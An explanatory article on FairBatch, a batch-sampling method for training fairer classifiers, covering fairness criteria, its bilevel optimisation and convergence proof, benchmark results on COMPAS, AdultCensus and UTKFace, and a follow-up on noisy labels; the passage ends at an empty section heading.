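# FairBatch and its follow-up on fair training under correlation shifts

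## Group fairness and the problem FairBatch set out to solve

FairBatch is a method for training machine-learning classifiers to treat groups of people, such as men and women, more equally. A classifier learns from small batches of examples, and FairBatch keeps adjusting each group's share of those batches during training according to how well the model is doing on each group. Yuji Roh, Steven Euijong Whang and Changho Suh of KAIST, in South Korea, developed it with Kangwook Lee of the University of Wisconsin-Madison. They wrote it up in 2020 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2021. KAIST's School of Electrical Engineering names Roh, then Whang's PhD student, as the leader of the research.

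Whang heads the KAIST Data Intelligence Lab, which works on responsible and trustworthy AI and on "data-centric" AI, meaning that its members look for remedies in the training data more than in the learning algorithm. The same four authors later wrote *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which addresses a weakness in FairBatch and most similar methods. These methods assume that the link between group and outcome is the same in the training data as it is where the model is used.

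### Minibatches and the trouble with averages

Suppose a bank wants to predict who will repay a loan. Each past customer supplies one training example: a set of features x (income, employment and so on) and a true label y, which is 1 for those who repaid and 0 for those who did not. The classifier turns x into a prediction ŷ by means of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is a search for parameters that make the average loss small:

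L = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₘ) / m

Here m is the number of examples and ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse.

The usual search procedure is stochastic gradient descent. The computer draws a small random sample of examples, called a minibatch, and calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss on that sample would respond to a small change in each parameter. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss and draws the next minibatch. One pass through the data is an epoch, and training usually takes many. A minibatch can stand in for the whole dataset if every example is equally likely to be selected, because its gradient then equals the full gradient on average. *FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) used minibatches of 200 examples on one of its main datasets and 1,000 on another.

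Nothing in this procedure looks at groups. Write z for the sensitive attribute, the feature that marks the groups to be treated equally, and split the average loss accordingly:

L = (m₀/m) · L₀ + (m₁/m) · L₁

L₀ and L₁ are the average losses within groups 0 and 1, and m₀ and m₁ are the groups' sizes. If group 1 supplies 90% of the examples, cutting its error by one percentage point lowers the average error even if group 0's error rises by eight points. So when a single model cannot fit both groups well, training will fit the larger one.

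Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a hypothetical example from college admissions. Students from a majority population hire SAT tutors, take the test several times and report only their best score, while students from a minority population do not. The same score then means different things in the two groups. A classifier that ignores group membership and minimises overall error will learn what the score means for the majority and make more errors on the minority. KAIST College of Engineering gives a similar example in an article on the lab's work: if the training data includes few women with high scores, a model may reject high-scoring women because it had so few examples to learn from.

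Besides lopsided averages, Chouldechova and Roth point to other sources of unfairness. Data can contain human bias, as when arrest records are used to measure crime. It can also depend on earlier decisions. For example, nobody can observe whether a prisoner who was never released would have reoffended. Roh and colleagues claim that FairBatch addresses the averaging problem and some cases of biased labels, but they do not claim that it makes up for data that was never collected.

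### What counts as equal treatment

Group fairness requires some statistic of a model's predictions to be equal across groups. Researchers disagree about which statistic to use, and the same model can be fair by one and unfair by another. For example, a hypothetical bank might test its classifier on 100 applicants from each of two groups and lend to everyone with a positive prediction.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 | Both groups |
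|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Would repay (y = 1) | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Would default (y = 0) | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Would default and get a loan | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| All who get a loan | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Demographic parity requires that every group receive positive predictions at the same rate. The classifier does not satisfy it, because it approves loans for 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0.

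Equal opportunity requires that, among people whose true label is positive, every group receives positive predictions at the same rate. The classifier here meets this requirement because 42 of the 60 good payers in group 1 and 28 of the 40 in group 0 get loans, which is 70% in each group.

Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people whose true label is negative, so accuracy must match across groups for each true label. The classifier also fails this requirement, because it correctly refuses 22 of 40 future defaulters in group 1 (55%) but 48 of 60 in group 0 (80%).

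Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. Demographic parity permits a bank to lend to good payers in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as it lends to the same percentage of each group. It also rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups differ in their true rates of positive outcomes. In the example above, a perfect classifier would lend to 60 people in group 1 and 40 in group 0. It would satisfy equalized odds but violate demographic parity as badly as the flawed classifier does.

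The objection is weaker when the labels themselves are suspect, because equal opportunity and equalized odds assume the labels are correct, while demographic parity does not use them. Chouldechova and Roth stress that all three criteria protect only the average member of a group, with no guarantee for any individual or for a subgroup such as older women.

To say how far a model falls short, both papers by Roh and colleagues use a quantity they call disparity. It is the largest distance between any group's rate and the overall rate, and 0 means perfect fairness. For demographic parity,

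disparity = max over z of | Pr(ŷ = 1 | z) − Pr(ŷ = 1) |

The formula for equal opportunity is the same, except that both probabilities cover only people with y = 1. The formula for equalized odds compares the accuracies Pr(ŷ = y | z, y) and Pr(ŷ = y | y), and takes the largest absolute difference over both groups and both labels.

In the bank example, the two groups' lending rates are 0.6 and 0.4, and the overall rate is 0.5. The groups differ by 0.2, but demographic parity disparity is measured from the overall rate, so it is 0.1. The equal opportunity disparity is 0. The equalized odds disparity is 0.15, because the bank correctly refuses 70% of all future defaulters but only 55% of those in group 1, the group furthest from the overall figure.

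With two groups, the demographic parity disparity equals the gap between them multiplied by the larger group's share of the population. It is half the gap when the groups are equal in size and approaches the whole gap when one group makes up almost the whole population. Other researchers measure the gap directly. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) subtracts one group's positive rate from the other's, and for equalized odds it adds up the gaps for the two labels. Its formulas would give the bank 0.2 and 0.25 where those of Roh and colleagues give 0.1 and 0.15, so a low disparity in the FairBatch papers is not directly comparable with a figure from elsewhere. The abbreviation "EO" also changes meaning, from equal opportunity in the FairBatch paper to equalized odds in the 2023 one.

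### Existing remedies and the complaint against them

Methods for making a classifier fairer fall into three families. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for instance by giving some examples more weight or correcting labels. In-processing changes the training, usually by penalizing unfairness as well as error. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's outputs, for example by setting a different cut-off score for each group.

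Roh and colleagues complain in the FairBatch paper that most fairness methods require broad changes to the data preparation, the training procedure or the outputs. Modern machine-learning systems consist of many interlocking components, so an engineer with a working system may reasonably decline to make such changes. FairBatch replaces only the component that picks the minibatches, which means changing a single line of code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

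This complaint fits some methods better than others. Hardt and colleagues made much the same argument for post-processing in 2016, because their method needs no change to a possibly complex training pipeline. But it does need each person's group membership at the moment of decision, which a lender may be unable or unwilling to use. Reweighting the examples once before training also requires little change to the pipeline. The case for FairBatch therefore has to rest on how fair and accurate its models are as well as on convenience, so the paper compares it with several established methods.

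Two of these are pre-processing methods. Reweighing, by Kamiran and Calders, gives examples fixed weights so that label and group become independent. In the bank's data, a good payer from group 0 would get a weight of 1.25 and one from group 1 a weight of about 0.83. Label bias correction, by Jiang and Nachum, trains a full model repeatedly, revising the weights each time to bring the data closer to an unbiased distribution.

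The other three are in-processing methods. Fairness constraints, by Zafar and colleagues, add a penalty for unfairness to the loss. Adversarial debiasing, by Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, trains the classifier against a second model that is trained to infer people's group from the predictions. AdaFair, by Iosifidis and Ntoutsi, builds a series of models and gives more weight in each round to the examples that earlier models misclassified or treated unfairly. AdaFair is the most similar to FairBatch, but it adjusts its weights between models, whereas FairBatch adjusts its batches while training a single model. The 2023 paper classes FairBatch as in-processing too.

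### The two benchmark datasets

Most of the evidence on FairBatch comes from COMPAS and AdultCensus, the two public datasets that fairness researchers use most. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) counted 118 articles that used AdultCensus (usually called Adult) and 81 that used COMPAS.

The COMPAS dataset is named after a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) reported that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. This disparity violates equalized odds, as defined above, with race as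 the sensitive attribute.

Roh and colleagues use 5,278 of the records to train new classifiers that predict who will reoffend, rather than testing the tool itself. ProPublica's main sample had 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants, which add up to exactly 5,278, so the researchers evidently worked with a version that leaves out everyone else. Although this version selects defendants by race, both papers use gender as the sensitive attribute and don't include race in the fairness measure.

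Gender is still a defensible choice, because ProPublica found that women the tool rated high risk reoffended less often than men with the same rating (47.5% against 61.2%). But good results by gender don't show how well a method would handle the racial disparity that made this dataset famous.

Fabris and colleagues point out that the labels record new arrests, not new offences, and so reflect where and whom the police choose to arrest. A classifier can satisfy equal opportunity on such labels without being fair to the people who actually do not reoffend. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also identifies a data-processing mistake that left too large a share of reoffenders in ProPublica's two-year datasets.

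AdultCensus comes from a United States population survey of March 1994, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Le Quy and colleagues count 48,842 people in the full dataset, or 45,222 without incomplete records. About two-thirds are men, and roughly one person in four earns above the threshold. Roh and colleagues use 43,131 records; a filter by race like the one for COMPAS probably explains the difference.

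As Fabris and colleagues note, income prediction is a rather contrived task, and a model's accuracy and fairness both depend heavily on the income threshold. They advise scepticism towards sweeping real-world claims based on either dataset. Both datasets remain useful for comparing methods under the same conditions, which is how the FairBatch experiments use them.

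## How FairBatch chooses each minibatch

Changing how minibatches are drawn is enough to produce a different classifier, because the sampling rule determines which average the training minimises.

### Sampling as a way of weighting

Ordinary training gives each of the m examples the same chance of selection, 1/m. Suppose instead that a sampler draws example i with probability pᵢ, where the probabilities add up to 1. The gradient from a single draw is ∇ℓ₁ with probability p₁, ∇ℓ₂ with probability p₂, and so on, so its average value is

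p₁∇ℓ₁ + p₂∇ℓ₂ + … + pₘ∇ℓₘ

A minibatch averages several such draws and has the same expected gradient. But this sum is exactly the gradient of

L′ = p₁ℓ₁ + p₂ℓ₂ + … + pₘℓₘ

which is a weighted version of the average loss. In statistical terms, the minibatch gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of L′. Unmodified training code will therefore minimise L′ in place of L. Doubling an example's chance of selection has the same effect, on average, as doubling its weight in the loss.

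FairBatch applies this to whole subsets of the data. It picks a combination of label and group, such as "positive label, group 0", with a set probability, and then picks an example from that subset uniformly at random. The probability of picking a subset becomes the weight on its average loss in L′.

### The two nested problems

The sampling ratios that make the classifier fair cannot be determined from the data before training, because their effect depends on the model trained with them. Roh and colleagues therefore set up a bilevel optimization, in which the objective of an outer problem depends on the solution of an inner one. The inner problem is to train the model at given sampling ratios, and the outer problem is to find the ratios whose trained model has the smallest disparity.

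For equal opportunity with two groups, one sampling ratio λ is enough. Write L₁₀ for the average loss over examples with label 1 in group 0, and L₁₁ for label 1 in group 1 (the label always comes first). L₋ is the average loss over all negative examples, and s₊ and s₋ are the shares of positive and negative examples in the training data. The sampler picks group 0's positives with probability λ, group 1's positives with probability s₊ − λ, and negatives with probability s₋. The full problem is:

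Outer: choose λ between 0 and s₊ to minimise | L₁₀(w(λ)) − L₁₁(w(λ)) |

Inner: w(λ) = the parameters w that minimise λ·L₁₀(w) + (s₊ − λ)·L₁₁(w) + s₋·L₋(w)

The outer objective matches equal opportunity if the loss is 0/1 error, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. L₁₀ is then the fraction of group 0's positives that the classifier wrongly rejects, and equal opportunity holds when that fraction is the same in group 1. Changing λ only changes how the batch's positives are split between the two groups. When λ equals the fraction of the data made up of group 0's positives, the inner objective is the ordinary average loss.

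The other two fairness measures need two ratios each, and the outer problem then minimises the larger of two gaps.

| Measure | What each λ divides | Losses to equalise |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | λ: positives between the groups | L₁₀ and L₁₁ |
| Equalized odds | λ₁: negatives between the groups; λ₂: positives between the groups | L₀₀ and L₀₁; L₁₀ and L₁₁ |
| Demographic parity (simple form) | λ₁: group 0 between the labels; λ₂: group 1 between the labels | L₀₀ and L₁₀; L₀₁ and L₁₁ |

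For equalized odds, the inner objective becomes λ₁·L₀₀ + (s₋ − λ₁)·L₀₁ + λ₂·L₁₀ + (s₊ − λ₂)·L₁₁.

Demographic parity works differently because it concerns how often a group receives positive predictions, right or wrong. Training on more of a group's positives and fewer of its negatives pushes the classifier towards accepting that group's members, so each λ sets the split between positive and negative examples within one group. The simple form in the table requires all four combinations of label and group to be equally large. If the classifier then errs equally often on a group's positives and negatives, it wrongly accepts as many people as it wrongly rejects, and half the group receives positive predictions. When this holds for both groups, their rates of positive predictions match.

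Real data, including AdultCensus, seldom divides so evenly. For the general case, Roh and colleagues give two conditions in an appendix: wrongly rejected positives must make up the same share of each group, and so must correctly rejected negatives. Together these make the total rejection rates equal. They are stricter than necessary, since a surplus in one share could offset a deficit in the other. Zeng, Chen and Lee (2021), in *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning*, adapted FairBatch to data held by several organisations and replaced the pair with a single condition that is both necessary and sufficient. (Lee is one of FairBatch's inventors.)

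### One epoch, step by step

Solving the bilevel problem exactly would mean training a model to completion for every λ under consideration. FairBatch saves time by adjusting λ while a single model trains. Roh and colleagues update it after each epoch, or after a set number of minibatches, as follows:

1. Run the current model on the whole training set and record the loss on each example.
2. Average the losses within each combination of label and group, and calculate the gaps.
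3. Take the λ that belongs to the largest gap and move it by a fixed step α, so that the worse-off group gets more places in the batch. Leave any other λ unchanged.
4. Draw the next epoch's minibatches at the new ratios.

For equal opportunity, λ increases by α if L₁₀ is larger than L₁₁, decreases by α if L₁₀ is smaller, and otherwise does not change. One sentence in the paper has the direction reversed, but in both the formula beside it and Roh and colleagues' pseudocode, λ increases when its group has the higher loss.

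The demographic parity version calculates every loss as though the true label were positive, so a high loss means the model gives someone a low chance of a positive prediction, whatever their true label. If the negatives' loss weighs more heavily in group 0 than in group 1, the sampler draws fewer of group 0's negatives and more of its positives.

Suppose a training set for equal opportunity has 1,000 examples, with 100 positives in group 0, 300 positives in group 1 and 600 negatives. Training starts at λ = 0.1, so a batch of 100 contains 10 positives from group 0, 30 positives from group 1 and 60 negatives. If α is 0.005 and group 0's positives have the higher average loss at each of the first 20 updates, λ rises to 0.1 + 20 × 0.005 = 0.2. The batch then contains 20 positives from each group and 60 negatives.

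At that point each positive example from group 0 is twice as likely to be selected as it was originally, and three times as likely as a positive from group 1. An epoch of ten batches has 200 places for group 0's 100 positives, so each appears twice on average. The 300 positives from group 1 also get 200 places, so at least 100 of them are left out. If group 0 still had the higher loss at 20/20/60, λ would keep rising even though the batch already had equal numbers of positives from each group. Its limit is 0.4, where the batch would contain no positives from group 1.

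A larger step size α adjusts λ faster but less precisely. Roh and colleagues try values between 0.0001 and 0.05 and use cross-validation to choose one that gives high accuracy with little unfairness. In the example, moving λ from 0.1 to 0.2 would take 1,000 updates with α = 0.0001 and two with α = 0.05. But with α = 0.05, each later correction would shift five places in a batch of 100, and λ could keep jumping back and forth across the best value.

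To lose less accuracy, a user can also set a threshold so that λ changes only when the disparity exceeds it. FairBatch sets only each subset's share of the batch, so a second method can choose the examples within each subset, for instance by favouring those with high losses to speed up training.

### What the one-line change requires

In PyTorch, a sampler determines which examples the data loader fetches. The advertised one-line change replaces the usual sampler with FairBatch's. One line is enough because the new sampler does the extra work itself, but it needs the current model, the loss function and the complete training data, including a group label for every example. KAIST EE links to the sampler's source code.

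That last requirement will rule out FairBatch for organisations that do not record gender or race, or are not allowed to use them. The finished classifier, however, does not need an applicant's group as an input. FairBatch also needs more computing time. Each batch takes about 1.5 times as long as in plain logistic regression because of the additional pass over the training set, and tuning α requires several training runs.

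The formulas leave some practical details open, which Inria, the French national institute for computer science, settled in its own version. Inria's code starts each λ at the corresponding share in the data, so training begins as usual. It keeps λ within its permitted range, reuses examples when a subset is too small to fill its places, and rounds each subset's share of the batch to a whole number of examples. With the default α of 0.005, each update shifts a batch of 100 by half an example, so the batch's makeup changes only about every second update, and less often in smaller batches.

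### Why a single λ settles down

Roh and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the best value when there is only one λ. They write the inner objective as λf + (c − λ)g + h, where f and g are the two losses to equalise, c is a constant and h is everything that λ does not affect. For equal opportunity, f is L₁₀, g is L₁₁, c is s₊ and h is s₋·L₋, the term for the negatives.

Lemma 1 states that the disparity |f − g| is quasiconvex in λ, which means that as λ increases, the disparity never falls again once it has risen. Its graph therefore has a single valley, possibly with flat stretches, so the search can't get stuck in a second one. The disparity need not be convex, and Roh and colleagues give an example where it is not convex, even though f and g are both strongly convex.

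The proof shows that f − g can never increase as λ increases, which makes sense, since a larger λ puts more weight on f. Let w be the fully trained model at λ and w′ the fully trained model at some smaller value λ′. Each has the lowest possible objective at its own setting:

λf(w) + (c − λ)g(w) + h(w) ≤ λf(w′) + (c − λ)g(w′) + h(w′)

λ′f(w′) + (c − λ′)g(w′) + h(w′) ≤ λ′f(w) + (c − λ′)g(w) + h(w)

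Adding the two lines and cancelling gives

(λ − λ′) · [ (f(w) − g(w)) − (f(w′) − g(w′)) ] ≤ 0

As λ increases, f − g never increases, so it can change from positive to negative at most once. Its absolute value therefore never rises before reaching its minimum and never falls afterward. The minimum lies at a higher λ when f is larger than g, and at a lower λ when g is larger. FairBatch can therefore move λ in the right direction by checking only which group has the higher loss.

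Proposition 1 follows almost at once. If λ* is the best value, then after t updates the distance between λ and λ* is at most

max( starting distance − tα, α )

Each update moves λ closer to λ* by α until the two are within α of each other. After that, λ may overshoot λ*, but never by more than α. If λ* were 0.2 in the example above, λ would be within 0.005 of it after 19 updates.

The bound on λ does not limit the remaining disparity. If group 0 is still worse off when λ reaches the top of its range, that value is the best λ, and some unfairness remains that no sampling ratio would remove.

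### Where the theory and the algorithm part ways

The guarantee covers only a single λ, which in practice means equal opportunity with two groups. Even then, its assumptions don't quite match the paper's setup. Roh and colleagues prove Lemma 1 under either of two conditions. The first is that h is zero, which fails for equal opportunity because h is the loss on the negatives. The second is that the losses are twice differentiable and the inner objective curves upwards in every direction at its minimum, but the paper defines its losses as 0/1 error, which jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful derivatives.

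This gap is easy to close, because h cancels in the addition above, whatever h is, and the argument doesn't require smooth losses. It does require that both models minimise their objectives exactly and that the same losses appear in the inner and outer problems, and these requirements are harder to meet.

Gradient descent cannot minimise 0/1 error, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves the error unchanged. Training therefore uses a smooth loss, and the pseudocode compares group averages of that loss. So the proof can at best show that FairBatch equalises the groups' average training losses. Zeng and colleagues describe the disparity formula as a surrogate when the loss is not 0/1 error.

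Equal average losses do not guarantee equal treatment. Suppose each group has two good payers, and the loss is the usual logistic loss, −ln(p), where p is the predicted probability of repayment. Both people in group 0 have p = 0.6, while those in group 1 have 0.9 and 0.4. The average loss is 0.51 in both groups, so FairBatch would not change λ. But a bank that lends when p is above 0.5 would approve both people in group 0 and only one in group 1. Experiments on each dataset have to check how closely the surrogate tracks real disparity.

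The proof assumes that the model is trained to an exact minimum at every value of λ, but FairBatch typically updates λ after one epoch. An update based on a partly trained model can move λ in the wrong direction. Zeng and colleagues proved that their own version converges, but only for two groups and only in the limit of indefinite training between updates of λ. Roh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee for neural networks, whose losses are not convex, and rely on their experiments.

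In *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) prove convergence for a related method that updates the weights and the model together but gives each group a single weight. The proof doesn't carry over to FairBatch, whose weights also depend on the label. They avoid label-dependent weights because using one weight per group, under mild conditions, produces a model where one group's loss can't be lowered without raising another's. FairBatch has no such guarantee, so it may reach equality partly by making predictions for one group needlessly worse.

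Reweighting has a more basic problem when a model has more parameters than training examples. Such a model can fit every example perfectly, and then every weighted average of the losses is zero. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the unweighted average loss.) For linear models with squared loss and linearly independent training inputs, they proved that any weighting scheme that brings the training error to zero ends at the same parameters as ordinary training, even if the weights change during training. They proved a similar result for very wide neural networks, provided the example weights converge to positive values.

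To illustrate the linear result, they trained a 784-parameter model on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training and training with fixed or adaptive weights all converged to the same model. Mild regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme parameters, helps only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data.

Another problem is that FairBatch measures unfairness on the training set. Once a model fits every training example, the gaps between groups there vanish and FairBatch has no signal for adjusting λ, even if the model's errors on new people are very unequal. The theory is therefore most relevant to small models such as logistic regression, which Roh and colleagues use in most of their experiments, and to large models whose training is stopped early.

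### Several ratios and many groups

With two or more λs, calculating the best direction to move them takes a lot of computation. Each λ affects the largest gap through the shared parameters. The exact effect depends on the Hessian, the matrix of the inner objective's second derivatives, which has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters.

Roh and colleagues avoid the calculation by moving only the λ that belongs to the largest gap. If fᵢ and gᵢ are the two losses in that gap and H is the Hessian, the gap fᵢ − gᵢ changes with its own λ at the rate

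−(∇fᵢ − ∇gᵢ)ᵀ H⁻¹ (∇fᵢ − ∇gᵢ)

This can't be positive when the inner objective curves upwards in every direction, so we know which way to move λ without computing H. The other λs affect the gap less directly, and Roh and colleagues argue that these effects will usually be smaller if the gradient differences have similar lengths. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but fixing one gap can widen another, and the proof for a single λ doesn't rule out the procedure going back and forth between them. Zeng and colleagues moved all the λs at once, each in proportion to its own gap.

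When there are more than two groups, Roh and colleagues' implementation compares only neighbours in a list: group 0 with group 1, group 1 with group 2, and so on. For n groups, this takes n − 1 comparisons instead of the n(n − 1)/2 needed to compare every pair, or four instead of ten for five groups. However, errors can add up along the list. If each neighbouring pair differs by 0.02, the first and last of five groups may differ by 0.08. Zeng and colleagues instead compare every group with group 0, which also takes n − 1 comparisons but limits the difference between any two groups to twice the largest measured gap. They describe the original FairBatch algorithm as limited to two groups, and Inria's version supports only two groups and two labels.

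For tasks with more than two labels, such as sorting people into age brackets, Roh and colleagues give each label its own set of λs. Under equalized odds, each update adjusts only the λs for the label with the largest current disparity.

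## How FairBatch performed, and how others have used and judged it

The proof behind FairBatch covers so few cases that only experiments can show whether it makes real classifiers fairer. Most of the experiments in Roh and colleagues' 2021 conference paper used logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability.

### Tests on small datasets

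The FairBatch experiments used COMPAS and AdultCensus, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and 3,000 artificial examples in which members of group 1 are more likely to have positive labels. The test sets were a held-out third of the artificial data and a held-out fifth of the real data, and the results are averages of ten runs with different random seeds.

FairBatch was tested against the five established methods described earlier and "Cutting", which discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. The table lists each method's accuracy, followed by its equal opportunity disparity.

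| Method | Artificial data | COMPAS | AdultCensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic regression | 88.5% / 0.115 | 68.1% / 0.239 | 84.5% / 0.054 |
| Cutting | 85.8% / 0.028 | 67.4% / 0.055 | 80.2% / 0.054 |
| Reweighing | 85.8% / 0.020 | 68.5% / 0.137 | 83.5% / 0.134 |
| Label bias correction | 85.8% / 0.022 | 67.3% / 0.031 | 84.1% / 0.011 |
| Fairness constraints | 83.3% / 0.007 | 65.6% / 0.059 | 84.4% / 0.021 |
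| Adversarial debiasing | 83.7% / 0.026 | 68.3% / 0.067 | 84.1% / 0.016 |
| AdaFair | 86.8% / 0.043 | 66.4% / 0.018 | 84.4% / 0.038 |
| FairBatch | 85.5% / 0.012 | 68.1% / 0.022 | 84.4% / 0.011 |

On COMPAS, FairBatch removed about nine-tenths of the disparity without reducing accuracy. AdaFair scored 0.004 better on fairness, but that difference amounts to a handful of predictions in a test set of about 1,050 people, and AdaFair was less accurate. No other method beat FairBatch on both accuracy and fairness in any column of the results table.

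The comparison is slightly unfair to reweighing, which more than doubled the disparity on AdultCensus. Reweighing makes label and group independent, so it naturally targets demographic parity, and by that measure it reduced the AdultCensus disparity from 0.125 to 0.052.

FairBatch did even better on demographic parity. It reached a disparity of 0.010 on AdultCensus, where accuracy fell from 84.5% to 82.3%, and cut disparity on COMPAS from 0.192 to 0.036, again with no change in accuracy. The COMPAS figure varied by about 0.023 between runs, so a single run could be much fairer or less fair. On the artificial data, disparity fell from 0.257 to 0.040, but accuracy dropped from 88.5% to 79.4%. Some loss of accuracy was inevitable because the two groups have different rates of positive labels. Label bias correction reached a similar disparity with 76.8% accuracy.

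FairBatch's weakest result was for equalized odds on the artificial data, where it tied with reweighing at a disparity of 0.038 and the other five methods were fairer and more accurate. It had the lowest disparity on COMPAS (0.052, against 0.239 for plain training), but on AdultCensus it only reduced disparity from 0.056 to 0.036, while label bias correction reached 0.027. The lack of a proof for two λs can't fully explain the weak equalized odds results, since demographic parity also needs two.

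Jung, Park and colleagues (2023) point out in *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* that a model could predict a low income for everyone in the Adult data and be right 75.2% of the time, with no disparity. FairBatch's 84.4% accuracy is well above that baseline, but some later results with FairBatch are not clearly above the equivalent baseline for their own datasets.

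### How fast it is

Roh and colleagues describe FairBatch as 22.5 to 96 times faster than AdaFair, based on the number of epochs each needed. On COMPAS, for example, AdaFair needed 9,600 epochs and FairBatch 100. By the paper's timings, FairBatch was about 17 to 72 times faster. It took 3 seconds on COMPAS, compared with 215 for AdaFair, and 47 seconds on AdultCensus, compared with 792.

FairBatch still saves a lot of training. It seems to do in one training run roughly what AdaFair does in many, and the two methods adjusted their weights in broadly similar ways on the artificial data.

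FairBatch is not consistently faster than other methods that train a single model. Adversarial debiasing was faster on two of the three datasets, and fairness constraints took slightly less time on COMPAS. Plain logistic regression took 6 seconds on COMPAS and 23 on AdultCensus. Each batch takes longer with FairBatch than with plain logistic regression, so FairBatch was faster on COMPAS only because it stopped after 100 epochs instead of 300.

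### Fine-tuning image classifiers

Retraining a large model from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Roh and colleagues also tried using FairBatch to make existing models fairer. They further trained two image-recognition networks, ResNet18 and GoogLeNet, on UTKFace, a set of 23,708 face photographs. Race was the sensitive attribute, and the networks predicted either gender or one of four age bands. The table gives accuracy and equalized odds disparity.

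| Task and network | Original | Cutting | FairBatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, ResNet18 | 89.3% / 0.086 | 59.2% / 0.099 | 89.4% / 0.063 |
| Gender, GoogLeNet | 88.8% / 0.105 | 60.6% / 0.076 | 89.1% / 0.061 |
| Age, ResNet18 | 72.2% / 0.311 | 46.6% / 0.139 | 75.8% / 0.220 |
| Age, GoogLeNet | 74.6% / 0.294 | 49.5% / 0.168 | 74.1% / 0.202 |

Cutting produced the lower disparity for age, but accuracy fell to 60%, which is not far above guessing on a two-way choice. A model that does badly on every group has little room to do worse on some than on others. FairBatch kept accuracy about the same but left a disparity above 0.2 for age, so for at least one race and age band the networks' predictions were still more than 20 percentage points away from the overall pattern.

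This test compared FairBatch only with Cutting, so the results don't show how it compares with stronger methods on images. They do show that FairBatch can affect networks with millions of parameters. Reweighting stops working on such networks if training continues until the model fits every example, but FairBatch ran for only 8 to 30 epochs here, which may have been too few to reach that point.

Roh and colleagues also tested FairBatch together with loss-based sampling, which draws high-loss examples more often within each group. On the artificial data, the combination achieved similar fairness in about 50 fewer epochs than FairBatch alone, which trained for 300 epochs for equal opportunity and 450 for demographic parity.

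### Corrupted labels

FairBatch gives groups with high losses more places in each training batch. But wrong labels can also raise a group's loss, and then FairBatch trains the model on more bad data. The usual defence against wrong labels, iterative trimmed loss minimization (ITLM), instead assumes that high-loss examples are corrupt and leaves them out.

The same four researchers took up this conflict in a NeurIPS paper, *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (Roh, Whang and colleagues, 2021). They first showed that ITLM can make a model less fair. In COMPAS, the combination of label and group with the fewest examples also had the highest loss in every epoch, so ITLM would discard its examples most. When they corrupted some labels, ITLM improved accuracy but increased disparity.

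Their remedy is to pick the examples with the lowest total loss, subject to two kinds of limit. The selection may not exceed the estimated number of clean examples, and no group may take more than a set share of the places for each label. FairBatch's update rule determines those shares. Finding the best selection is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items without exceeding several limits at once. Exact methods for it take far too long to run in every epoch, so the researchers use a greedy shortcut:

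1. Sort all the training examples from lowest loss to highest.
2. Go down the list and keep each example unless it would break a limit.
3. Give extra weight to any group that ends up with fewer places than its share.
4. Train on the selected examples for one epoch, then update the shares as FairBatch does.

They tested this with logistic regression, flipping 10% of the training labels and leaving the test labels correct. The next table shows accuracy and demographic parity disparity on artificial data when the flips targeted one group. FR-Train, an earlier method by the same team, trains the classifier against two other models, one checking for unfairness and one for corrupted data. It needs a separate set of examples with clean labels.

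| Method | Accuracy | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic regression | 60.0% | 0.300 |
| ITLM alone | 71.9% | 0.287 |
| FairBatch alone | 52.6% | 0.082 |
| ITLM, then FairBatch | 70.4% | 0.067 |
| New method | 72.0% | 0.039 |
| FR-Train | 70.6% | 0.079 |

On data with unreliable labels, FairBatch alone still made the model fairer, but the model's accuracy fell below that of plain training and close to chance. Running ITLM first recovered most of the lost accuracy. The combined method did better still, presumably because it never discards too much of a small group.

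The new method is less convincing on COMPAS. With ordinary label flipping, it reached an equalized odds disparity of 0.044 but only 52.1% accuracy. In a slightly different version of COMPAS used by Jung and colleagues, about 54% of people have the more common outcome, so predicting that outcome for everyone would probably have been more accurate, with no disparity. FR-Train reached 62.0% accuracy with a disparity of 0.074, but most of its lead in accuracy came from its clean examples. When Roh and colleagues instead gave it corrupted examples that ITLM had cleaned, its accuracy fell to 53.1%.

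The researchers conclude that the limits and the extra weights are both necessary, but the weights mattered much more on the artificial data. Removing the weights raised equalized odds disparity from 0.064 to 0.233, while removing the limits raised it only to 0.070. On COMPAS, both mattered. The selection step is slow. Training on COMPAS took 241 seconds, about the same as FR-Train, whereas plain FairBatch took 3 seconds in the earlier paper on different hardware. The researchers also assumed they knew what fraction of the labels was clean, which a user would have to estimate in practice.

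### Data held by several organisations

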